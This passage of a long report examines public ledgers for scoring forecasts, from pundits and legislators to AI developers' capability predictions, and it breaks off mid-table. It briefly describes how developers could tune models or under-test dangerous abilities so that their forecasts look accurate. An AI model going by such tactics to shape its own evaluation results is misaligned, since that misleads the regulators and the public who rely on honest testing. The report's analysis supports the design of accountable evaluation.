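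Hanson wants social pressure to discourage bad forecasts, as it discourages lateness in some cultures, where people remember who was late and think less of them. He would legalise bets and make it shameful to dodge one, though refusing can be sensible for someone who can't afford to lose. Changing how a few editors behave might be easier. The blogger who reprinted PunditTracker's description expected the site to have a real impact only once the media used it to question guests or decide whom to invite.

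### Letting language models keep score

If scoring pundits costs too much, AI could remove much of that cost. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a browser tool that would show readers how reliable a public figure has been. Language models would collect the person's past statements, pick out factual claims, predictions and promises, and check each against what happened. The tool would give a separate rating for each type of claim, and might warn that someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another.

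Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. Even at $300 each, assessing a thousand pundits would cost $300,000, and every reader could use the results. The Hamilton students needed a team of five, plus research assistants, to cover 26 people.

Small products like this already exist. Product Hunt's *Calibrated* describes a tracker that matches public figures' claims to prediction markets and computes Brier scores automatically. Sheydin's *FactTracker* describes one that uses Google's Gemini to extract predictions and check them when their deadlines pass. Neither description includes the software's error rate on claims or outcomes.

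Such errors can be serious. World Monitor (2026) published a scorecard of AI forecasts in July and declared its figures unreliable in October. An audit had found that the system recorded some outcomes without reading the data that determined them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a different probability from the one first published. Pundits are harder to score because they often don't give probabilities. A tracker has to find the prediction in a column or a conversation, decide whether the speaker meant it, and often assign its own number to a phrase like "very likely".

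Forethought thinks the errors could be made small enough for the ratings to be useful. That depends on the kind of error. If the software grades one prediction in ten wrongly at random, a pundit who is right 60% of the time will appear to be right 58% of the time, and one who is right 50% of the time will still appear to be right 50% of the time. The better pundit is still ahead, but telling them apart takes about one and a half times as many predictions as it would with perfect grading.

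Errors that favour one style of speaking do more damage. If the software accepts a fifth of a vague pundit's misses as hits, someone who is right 40% of the time will appear to be right 52% of the time and rank above a precise pundit who is right half the time. Forethought suggests averaging a vague claim's score over its plausible meanings, but this has a similar weakness. A claim that is true on some readings can never count as a complete miss, so a cautious pundit could protect her rating by being vague. The tool could discourage this by showing how many of her claims were too vague to grade clearly.

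Forethought also wants the tool to track who deletes old claims and who makes interesting ones, because otherwise the safest way to get a good rating would be to say only obvious things. It expects the social problems, such as getting people to use and trust the ratings and avoiding lawsuits, to be harder than the technical ones. Pundits with bad ratings will have a strong incentive to attack the tool, and might set up rival ones.

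Publishing the method and every grade would help, since a pundit could then point to a particular mistake instead of dismissing the whole rating. The operators should also have people regrade a random sample of claims and publish how often the human graders disagree with the software, separately for clear and vague claims and for each political side. Without those figures, a reader who sees a warning beside a columnist's name can't tell whether it reflects the columnist's record or the software's errors.

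## Whether public checking makes people more truthful

No published study compares pundits with and without public scores, but researchers have run controlled tests of whether fact-checking changes politicians' behavior. Fact-checkers mostly judge claims about the past and present. A politician can look up the unemployment rate before citing it, but even a careful and honest forecaster will often be wrong. These tests are therefore better evidence about honesty and care than about forecasting skill.

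### A warning to American legislators

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested whether the threat of exposure makes politicians more careful. Their experiment took place in the months before the November 2012 election and covered 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local affiliate.

The researchers sent three rounds of letters to a randomly chosen third of the legislators. The letters said that PolitiFact was active in the state, described how a bad rating might hurt a politician's reputation and career, and included two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". Another third received letters saying only that the researchers were studying the accuracy of political statements, and the rest received nothing.

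The researchers then counted how many legislators received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse before the election, and how many had claims questioned in a news article or blog post.

| Public criticism before the election | Warned (about 390) | Not warned (about 780) |
|---|---|---|
| "Half true" or worse from PolitiFact | 4 | 14 |
| Accuracy questioned in the media | 1 | 8 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

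The warning seems to have cut the risk of criticism by about half, but this result depends on only 27 legislators. If the letters had no effect, luck would produce a split at least this favourable about 7% of the time. If critics had caught two more of the warned legislators, that figure would have been about 20%. The main analysis gave a figure of 2.8%, but it counted only differences in the expected direction. Counting both directions would roughly double it.

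Nyhan and Reifler also measured criticism, which is only a rough guide to truthfulness. The warned legislators got as much press coverage as the others, so they hadn't gone silent, but Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that these legislators may have made fewer specific factual claims. The letters may also have worked by reminding legislators that honesty matters, much as an appeal for accuracy reduced partisan answers in surveys.

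A later study casts some doubt on the result. University of Macau's *Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (2023) reports a conceptual replication, which tested the same idea with somewhat different methods. It used a similar warning, based on a new partnership between local media and fact-checkers, and examined legislators' tweets around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. It found "limited evidence" that the warning made their posts more accurate, even in places the partnership covered. Tweets about an impeachment may be a hard test, since party loyalty is especially strong on that subject.

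### Checking Italian politicians

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, studied actual fact-checks instead of warnings. They followed 55 mid-ranking Italian members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021 and collected every statement the main news agencies recorded from them. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before. Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, then published a fact-check of the statement and tagged the politician on Twitter.

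These ten politicians had averaged 0.67 incorrect statements a week. After the fact-check they made about 0.38 fewer a week, relative to the others, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of that fall was probably regression to the mean, because the researchers picked people who had just made a mistake. When they allowed for this by comparing the ten with others who had also just made an incorrect statement, the fall was about 0.27.

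The fact-checks led politicians to make fewer false statements, but not more correct ones. Judging by the averages, the share of their checkable statements that were correct rose from about 62% to 79%, almost entirely because they left out false ones. Voters still benefit from that. A forecaster could improve her record on a public ledger in the same way, by skipping the questions she expected to get wrong, but readers would then lose her opinion on the questions where she was unsure.

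The evidence is weaker for Mattozzi and colleagues' suggestion that politicians also became vaguer to avoid scrutiny. The politicians seem mainly to have said less. The average number of statements fell from about 52 a week to 46, though this drop could be due to chance, and about 97% of the statements were uncheckable both before and after.

Fact-checking one politician had no detectable effect on colleagues in the same party or on the same parliamentary committee, even though the researchers advertised the fact-checks online in the area around parliament. If forecasters react similarly, a ledger that grades a few famous people won't make the others more careful. Forecasters also wait much longer for a verdict. Pagella Politica published its fact-checks the Monday after the false statement, while a forecast about 2030 can't be graded for years.

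### Registering medical trials

Medical researchers can mislead people in a way that resembles a forecaster hiding her misses. A trial may measure many outcomes, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths, and researchers can emphasise whichever looks best. Suppose they test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, so there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Public registries address this by having researchers name their main, or "primary", outcome before the trial starts.

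*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares trial results published before and after researchers began registering trials in advance. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials in advance and all of the later ones.

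The best evidence that registration caused this fall comes from the other outcomes in the later trials. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, at least 48% of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%. The earlier researchers had more of that freedom, and 7 of their 30 papers didn't specify a primary outcome.

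But every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around that time. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials, and journals were adopting stricter reporting rules. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration was the cause, but they could rule out one other explanation, that later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because about 60% of trials used placebos in both periods.

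Registering studies in advance has not ended selective reporting. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined data on 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% had at least one discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes, and that 50% to 75% had one in their secondary outcomes. Some of these changes were probably innocent, and some papers disclosed them. But *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had switched primary outcomes and that none of the 23 articles mentioned it. Researchers had also registered 49 of the 101 trials retrospectively, which is like a forecaster adding predictions to her ledger after the news has started to come in.

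Readers could catch a switch by comparing the paper with the registry, but few have the time. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015 this way, spending between one and seven hours on each. They found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 trials, counting minor outcomes as well as primary ones. They sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received, even though both had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials broke.

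Journals could instead look for discrepancies before they publish. Sending the registration details to peer reviewers seems not to be enough, since a trial of that idea found no effect. *Discrepancy review* tests the feasibility of a stronger version, in which one reviewer is assigned to compare the paper with its registration. A forecasting ledger's public archive likewise makes it possible to catch a forecaster who changes her criteria, but somebody still has to compare the versions and publish what they find.

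### Buying and selling online

Online marketplaces offer better evidence about whether public ratings make people behave better or just drive the bad ones away. Buyers on eBay used to hesitate to give a seller a bad rating because the seller could give them one in return. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. The economists Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl reported in 2016 that buyers then became more satisfied, especially with sellers who had been poorly rated before, while sellers didn't leave the site at a higher rate. The sellers therefore seem to have started behaving better.

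A before-and-after comparison can't completely rule out the effects of other changes at eBay. Sellers can also improve more easily than forecasters. A seller who gets complaints about slow delivery knows what to fix and can see the result within weeks. A forecaster may not know why she was wrong, though she can fairly easily stop exaggerating or using vague wording.

Ratings can also give people a reason to cheat. In 2022 Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio published a study of Amazon sellers who used private Facebook groups to buy fake reviews, typically by refunding customers who left five stars. The products' average ratings and sales rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

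Forecasters can't buy a better Brier score this way, because it is calculated from their predictions and the actual outcomes. But some ledgers let users vote on how hard a prediction was or whether a vague one came true, and a forecaster could pay for those votes or ask followers to cast them.

### Official budget forecasts

Governments regularly publish forecasts of economic growth and of their own budgets. They have an interest in making these forecasts optimistic, because that lets them promise more spending or lower taxes without admitting to a larger deficit. If a government collects 40% of national income in taxes and forecasts an economy 2% larger than the actual one, it will later receive about 0.8% of national income less than planned.

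In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that official forecasts from 33 countries were too optimistic on average. Governments overestimated their budget balances by about 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was worse during booms.

These forecasts already had most of the features of a public ledger. They were dated, numerical and published under the government's name, and anyone could later compare them with the official statistics, but they were evidently still biased. An election can also take place within three years, so the minister who made a forecast may no longer be in office when it proves wrong.

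Penalties for missing a target may even have made governments' forecasts worse. Frankel found that forecasts were more optimistic in countries subject to the euro area's deficit rules. Governments controlled their own forecasts, so one that expected to break the deficit limit could appear to comply by forecasting faster growth. This let it delay unpopular tax increases or spending cuts.

Chile was an exception. Frankel found that its official forecasts were not overly optimistic, even in booms. The government asks panels of independent experts to estimate the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper, a major source of its revenue. One country is limited evidence, but this arrangement stops ministers from choosing the most convenient assumptions.

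Many other countries now have fiscal councils, which are independent bodies that assess the government's budget plans and often its forecasts. Roel Beetsma and colleagues reported in 2019 that budget forecasts tended to be more accurate and less optimistic in countries with a council. But governments that set one up may already care more about sound budgets, so the councils may not account for the whole difference.

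Councils can also improve forecasts in two ways. Some, such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, produce the official forecast themselves. This may improve the published numbers without making any minister more honest, because the council doesn't share the finance ministry's reason to be optimistic. Other councils review forecasts that the ministry still writes. If those forecasts become less optimistic, the ministry has changed what it publishes, which is closer to what supporters of public ledgers hope for. Comparing countries with and without councils doesn't separate these two effects.

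### Independence, completeness and consequences

Checking seems to work best when the checker doesn't depend on the person being checked. eBay's buyers became more useful judges once sellers could no longer punish them. The medical journals were less dependent on the people they checked, but publishing a correction still meant admitting that their own editors had missed something. Rodney Brooks and the State of AI Report's team grade their own predictions, so they don't have to accept anyone else's verdict.

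The checker also needs a complete list of entries. The Italian researchers could tell that politicians had dropped false claims without adding true ones only because they had collected every statement. A tracker that recorded only the statements someone found interesting might have missed this. For forecasters, the simplest equivalent is a fixed set of questions that everyone must answer, with a blank counted as a forecast at the base rate.

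Finally, a bad record has to have consequences. Some may come from voters. *The Reputational Penalty* (Ausubel, Davies and Porter, 2025) reports three studies on abortion, a subject on which people rarely change their minds. Fact-checks lowered opinions of political figures who had spread misinformation. Platforms can also impose penalties. For *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues worked with the news agency AFP, which checks stories for Facebook, and collected data for 18 months. According to Indicator's report on the study, fact-checking can reduce the reach of false posts, and part of the reduction may come from users' own behaviour rather than Facebook's penalties.

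Raising the stakes is risky if the checker is weak or the list of questions has gaps. Amazon sellers bought reviews because ratings affected sales, and the euro area's deficit rules gave governments another reason to publish optimistic forecasts. An employer who tied bonuses to a self-graded ledger would probably get better grades long before she got better forecasts. She would do better to have an outsider do the grading and settle the list of questions before attaching money to the scores.

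## Proposals for AI developers to log capability predictions

A capability prediction is a forecast of what an AI system will be able to do by a certain date or at a given scale of training. Such forecasts are useful to developers because a large training run is expensive and may produce a model that needs extra security. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models. OpenAI planned to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped that other developers would do the same.

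### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results

OpenAI began with the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computing power, following a curve called a power law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used in training, c is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows.

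Suppose a tiny model has a loss of 4.2, one trained with 100 times more computing power has a loss of 2.6, and one trained with another 100 times more has a loss of 1.8. The loss fell by 1.6 and then by 0.8, so each hundredfold increase brings half the improvement of the one before. The next two increases should lower the loss by 0.4 and 0.2, to 1.2. OpenAI made a forecast of this kind shortly after GPT-4's training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and the forecast was very accurate.

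People can't tell from a loss of 1.2 what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. It found that the average logarithm of the pass rate moves towards zero along a similar curve. For example, a small model might solve a problem in 1% of attempts (a logarithm of −2) and one trained with ten times the computing power in 10% (−1). If each tenfold increase halves the logarithm, the next two models will solve it in about 32% and 56% of attempts.

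OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method also requires smaller models to solve each problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. This seriously limits the method's use for safety, since smaller models may entirely lack the abilities that worry governments most.

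Trends can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better. Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model's score depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong answers as well as how much it gives the right one. A model that gives the right answer a 30% probability gets the question wrong if it gives the others 40%, 20% and 10%, but gets it right if it gives them 25%, 25% and 20%.

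### A record that outsiders can check

OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before training. But it told readers about them afterwards, didn't say where it had registered them, and showed a chart for only one of the six groups of problems. Readers therefore have to trust OpenAI's account of what it predicted.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, kept a record that is easier to check, though only for tiny models. Howe trained 30 language models that differed only in their random starting points, and forecast when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. A simpler mechanism forms inside the model first, and it typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the run.

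Howe then published a fixed rule that predicted a 300-step window in which the ability would appear, and trained new models to test it. The ability appeared within the window in all 10 models of a wider design and in 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. Howe also built a language to fool the simple warning sign, and it gave false alarms for all 10 models that couldn't learn the ability. Because the predictions went into a public, time-stamped record before the results existed, readers can check the failures as well as the successes.

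Howe knew which mechanism to watch for. Developers have no equally well-understood warning sign for most abilities of large models, such as helping someone make a weapon, but they could easily keep the same kind of records.

### What Europe asks companies to forecast

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks companies that sign it to forecast when their models will become more dangerous. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

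Companies that sign divide major risks, such as cyberattacks, into tiers. They must then estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model that exceeds the highest" tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. Each company must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

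Companies could enter these estimates directly in a ledger, but the code doesn't require them to score the estimates. Each year, a company has to review whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. The instructions for that review don't include comparing old estimates with what happened.

The EU's AI Office could score the predictions itself. Companies have to give it an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, and every update needs a date, a version number and a list of changes. The Office could therefore keep each estimate and check it later, although companies submit their plans as "subject to change". It would learn more from probabilities than from ranges, because a company that gives a range as wide as "between 2027 and 2031" will rarely be wrong.

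Scoring also requires clear tiers, and companies write their own. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, includes a tier for models that can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. An outsider could test whether a model meets that tier. For manipulation, the draft has only a note that someone should define a measurable tier.

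### Proposals for forecasts before training

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that developers share their forecasts before each large training run. A company would state how capable it expects the model to be and whether the model might approach a risk threshold. It would also give the planned dates, the computing power and a description of the training data. A government could then check whether the forecast is consistent with the other details. For example, officials would have good reason to question a company that planned to use ten times more computing power than before but expected hardly any new abilities.

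Sixteen companies had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training. Belfield argues that they should therefore have these forecasts, so sharing them would add little work.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests. Many safety plans assume that a model will show a milder ability before a dangerous one, and that the gap between them will be wide enough for the tests to catch. If a company runs its tests each time computing power doubles, but the dangerous ability needs only 50% more computing power than the milder one, both may first appear in the same test. Under the proposal, outside experts would review such assumptions, and development would halt if the company couldn't justify them.

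A good forecasting record would help a company justify its assumptions, but Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that no such records existed. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2023 that predicting a new model's abilities was "like a fun guessing game".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that developers should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A prediction ledger would add a record of what each developer had expected to happen. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. If OpenAI had publicly logged a forecast of these abilities before training the model, outsiders could see how likely it had thought they were.

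### Amodei on AI-written code

Company leaders already make many capability predictions in speeches and interviews. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that it "may" be writing "essentially all" of the code after a year, according to a report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026).

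The later deadline for the 90% claim was 10 September 2025, but Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant. If he meant all code, he was almost certainly wrong. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the claim after six months, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but both estimates are far below 90%.

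They are close to a rival forecast from the same week. Fortune (2025) reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected AI to write 20% to 30% of code. But Krishna gave no date, so his forecast can't be properly graded either.

If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, he may have been about right. In autumn 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true now" at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Anthropic's figure depends on how it counted. If AI writes 1,000 lines, and an engineer deletes 700 of them and adds 100 of her own, AI has written 91% of all the lines but only 75% of those that remain.

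Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* therefore asks Anthropic to publish the figure and its method somewhere more formal, such as a system card (the document that reports a new model's test results). Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code after a year, as the post also points out, so that part of his claim can't be wrong.

| What Amodei may have meant | Deadline | Grade |
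|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of all code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | September 2025 | Probably about right, but nobody outside has measured it |
| AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Impossible to grade |

AI coding kept spreading quickly after the deadline. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that the head of Anthropic's coding tool hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. In March, Daring Fireball wrote that AI might well be generating over 90% of all new lines. If so, Amodei's broader claim came true after about 12 months instead of six. Simply grading the prediction "wrong" obscures that timing, as do later claims that he was right all along.

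### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

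OpenAI's researchers rely on these systems. By mid-August, the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every day worked by a person, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day. But as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure shows how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends three days on a failed experiment adds as much to the figure as one that spends three days on a successful experiment.

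The figures on task success are more relevant. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with working "under human direction", but a task of a few days is several times longer than those. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded.

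One piece of supporting evidence came in July, before the announcement, when the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human intern for most tasks. Brown works for OpenAI, but he is also the kind of person who would supervise such an intern.

OpenAI probably met the goal by its own definition. A stricter grader could reasonably ask how often the system completes tasks that take several days, and how its work compares with that of real interns. The original target may also have been more specific. AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that tracks AI forecasts, says the target included a system running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The September announcement doesn't mention this.

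Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern,' and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) observes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI could avoid grading itself on its 2028 goal by publishing a test for an "automated AI researcher" now and choosing an outsider to run it.

### Tracking what leaders say

A tracker could collect AI developers' public capability predictions without the companies' cooperation. AI Prophecy Index is a small example, with 56 predictions by Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra. None of them runs a major AI company, but a similar site could cover people who do.

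The site's AI-assisted grading is sometimes loose. It marks as confirmed a prediction that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon together earned over $270 billion from cloud computing. Much of that money came from ordinary storage and software, so the total doesn't show whether AI revenue reached $100 billion. Another entry, that no major developer has promised a set share of its resources to safety work at a critical moment, isn't a forecast because it describes the present.

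Anyone tracking company leaders' predictions would need to write down their interpretation of each claim soon after the leader makes it, and invite the leader to correct that interpretation. Amodei could have said in March 2025 whether he meant all code or only Anthropic's. If he had declined, the tracker could have published both interpretations and graded each.

### A year of scored questions

People can write much better questions than these. At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

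| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
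| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close, and on all five tests the median forecast was more accurate than assuming no change. But forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench. Some were partly forecasting what developers would publish, and expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

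The survey's respondents also underestimated how fast revenue would grow. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents would have forecast public concern more accurately by predicting no change. People who follow AI closely seem to have forecast test scores better than they forecast how the rest of the world would respond.

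Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts' average Brier score was about 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Forecasters gave a 40% chance to a rise in the persuasion rating, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and the organisers cancelled the question. Counting the removal as a "no" would have improved the average to 0.23, so with this few questions, OpenAI's decision to remove one category determined whether the forecasters did better than forecasting 50% every time.

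Even predictions about test scores took some judgement to settle. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had run the test on some of the newest models. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

### Tests that change and data that are missing

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones and concluded that the public data weren't good enough. Costa audited a selection of 62 AI systems. For 19 of the 27 closed systems, developers had not published the computing power used in training, and there were no outside estimates. METR had measured how long a task 26 of the systems could complete, but only seven of those also had a figure for training computing power. Anyone who wants to forecast ability from computing power, as OpenAI did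 for GPT-4, therefore has very little public data to work with.

New versions of a test can also change the apparent speed of progress. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its test. An eightfold improvement on the old version corresponded to about a twelvefold improvement on the new one. A forecaster who used the old trend to predict results on the new test would have looked too cautious, even if she had been right about the systems. The conversion is uncertain because it rests on only seven systems, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31.

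METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 main measurements in the audit, so a flaw in its tasks would affect most of them. This is a good reason for a ledger to use tests from several organisations and to run the old and new versions side by side whenever a test changes.

### When the forecaster controls the outcome

A developer can also make its own forecasts come true, as company managers can when they tell investors what profits to expect. In 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of more than 400 financial executives, in which 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Such cuts make the forecast look accurate but may leave the company worse off.

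An AI developer that has predicted a score of 80% could train its model on similar questions, allow it more attempts, or delay its release until it reaches that score. A developer that has predicted a low score on a dangerous ability could put little effort into testing for it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that testers can fail to find everything a model can do even when they try.

Forecasts in a ledger can cover the developer's best model, released or not, so that delaying a release doesn't help a forecast come true. An outside organisation should keep the test questions private and fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance. Developers could also, as OpenAI did, forecast what a model will do at a given amount of computing power, so that the release date doesn't matter. They could forecast the results of their rivals' models too, since they can't control those.

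Some of a developer's control over the capabilities it forecasts is welcome. If a developer forecasts that its next model could help people make biological weapons, and then removes the relevant training data, its forecast will look too high. Nobody should want it to leave the data in to protect its score. The developer could state in the entry that the forecast assumes the original plan, and add a dated note when the plan changes.

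### Too few models

A developer may train only a few major models a year, so its record will grow slowly. Forecasting many abilities for each model only partly makes up for this, because a model that does better than expected on one test will probably do better than expected on most others. If a company makes 25 forecasts for each of four models, and errors on the same model have a correlation of 0.25, the 100 forecasts contain about as much information as 14 independent ones.

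Barnett and Thiergart worry that models could become dangerous before anyone has a useful record of forecasts. Developers could collect results faster by also forecasting the capabilities of their smaller experimental models, as Howe did, but success in forecasting small models may not carry over to large ones. Governments could pool the records of several companies to learn which forecasting methods work. Even a short record could show that a company repeatedly gives a 5% chance to abilities its models turn out to have.

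### Trade secrets and sealed entries

Companies have good reasons to keep some forecasts private. Belfield acknowledges that a forecast could reveal a model's abilities, cost and release date to competitors, who might change their own plans in response. Belfield proposes that companies give sensitive details only to governments. This would warn officials, but the public couldn't check how well the company forecasts.

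A sealed entry would let the public check a developer's forecast later. When training starts, the developer would publish a hash of the forecast, give the full text to a regulator or an auditor, and set an opening date, such as the model's release or a year after training starts, whichever comes first. Without the one-year limit, a developer could hide an embarrassing forecast by never releasing the model. The regulator or auditor needs a copy because the public couldn't recover the text from the hash if the developer refused to reveal it.

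Sealing a forecast also prevents a company from using it to attract investors before anyone knows whether it is right. But it keeps useful warnings from hospitals, software companies and others who might need to prepare. For serious risks, the developer could publish one line at the start, for example that it sees at least a 10% chance of reaching the next tier, and seal the rest.

### Lawsuits, hype and understatement

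A company might fear that investors will sue it over a forecast that proves too optimistic. American securities law protects many forecasts by listed companies if the companies label them as forecasts and give meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Forecasts of danger pose a harder legal problem. If a company writes that its model has a 30% chance of enabling major cyberattacks and then takes no precautions, victims' lawyers will quote the forecast when they sue.

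If a logged forecast could be used as evidence against a company, the company might be more careful, or it might record a lower probability than it believes. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with a similar problem by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators could say the same about honest forecasts, while still holding companies responsible for what they did after making them.

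AI developers have reasons to distort their forecasts. Predicting rapid progress can help a developer attract investors, and predicting slow progress can help it avoid regulation, so it may give each audience a different forecast. A single ledger that investors and regulators can both read would make this harder. A slightly worse Brier score won't deter a company that hopes for a billion-dollar investment, so the ledger should also show whether each company's forecasts are usually too high or too low.

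Outsiders should grade developers' forecasts. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the big developers' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, governments and international bodies enforcing them. Those auditors could also grade forecasts, as long as a developer can't replace an auditor who gives it bad marks.

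### What an entry could look like

The entry below is for an imaginary developer and an imaginary test.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and date | Entry 14, filed on 4 January 2027, before training starts |
| Capability | Completing software tasks that take a skilled engineer one to five days, without human help |
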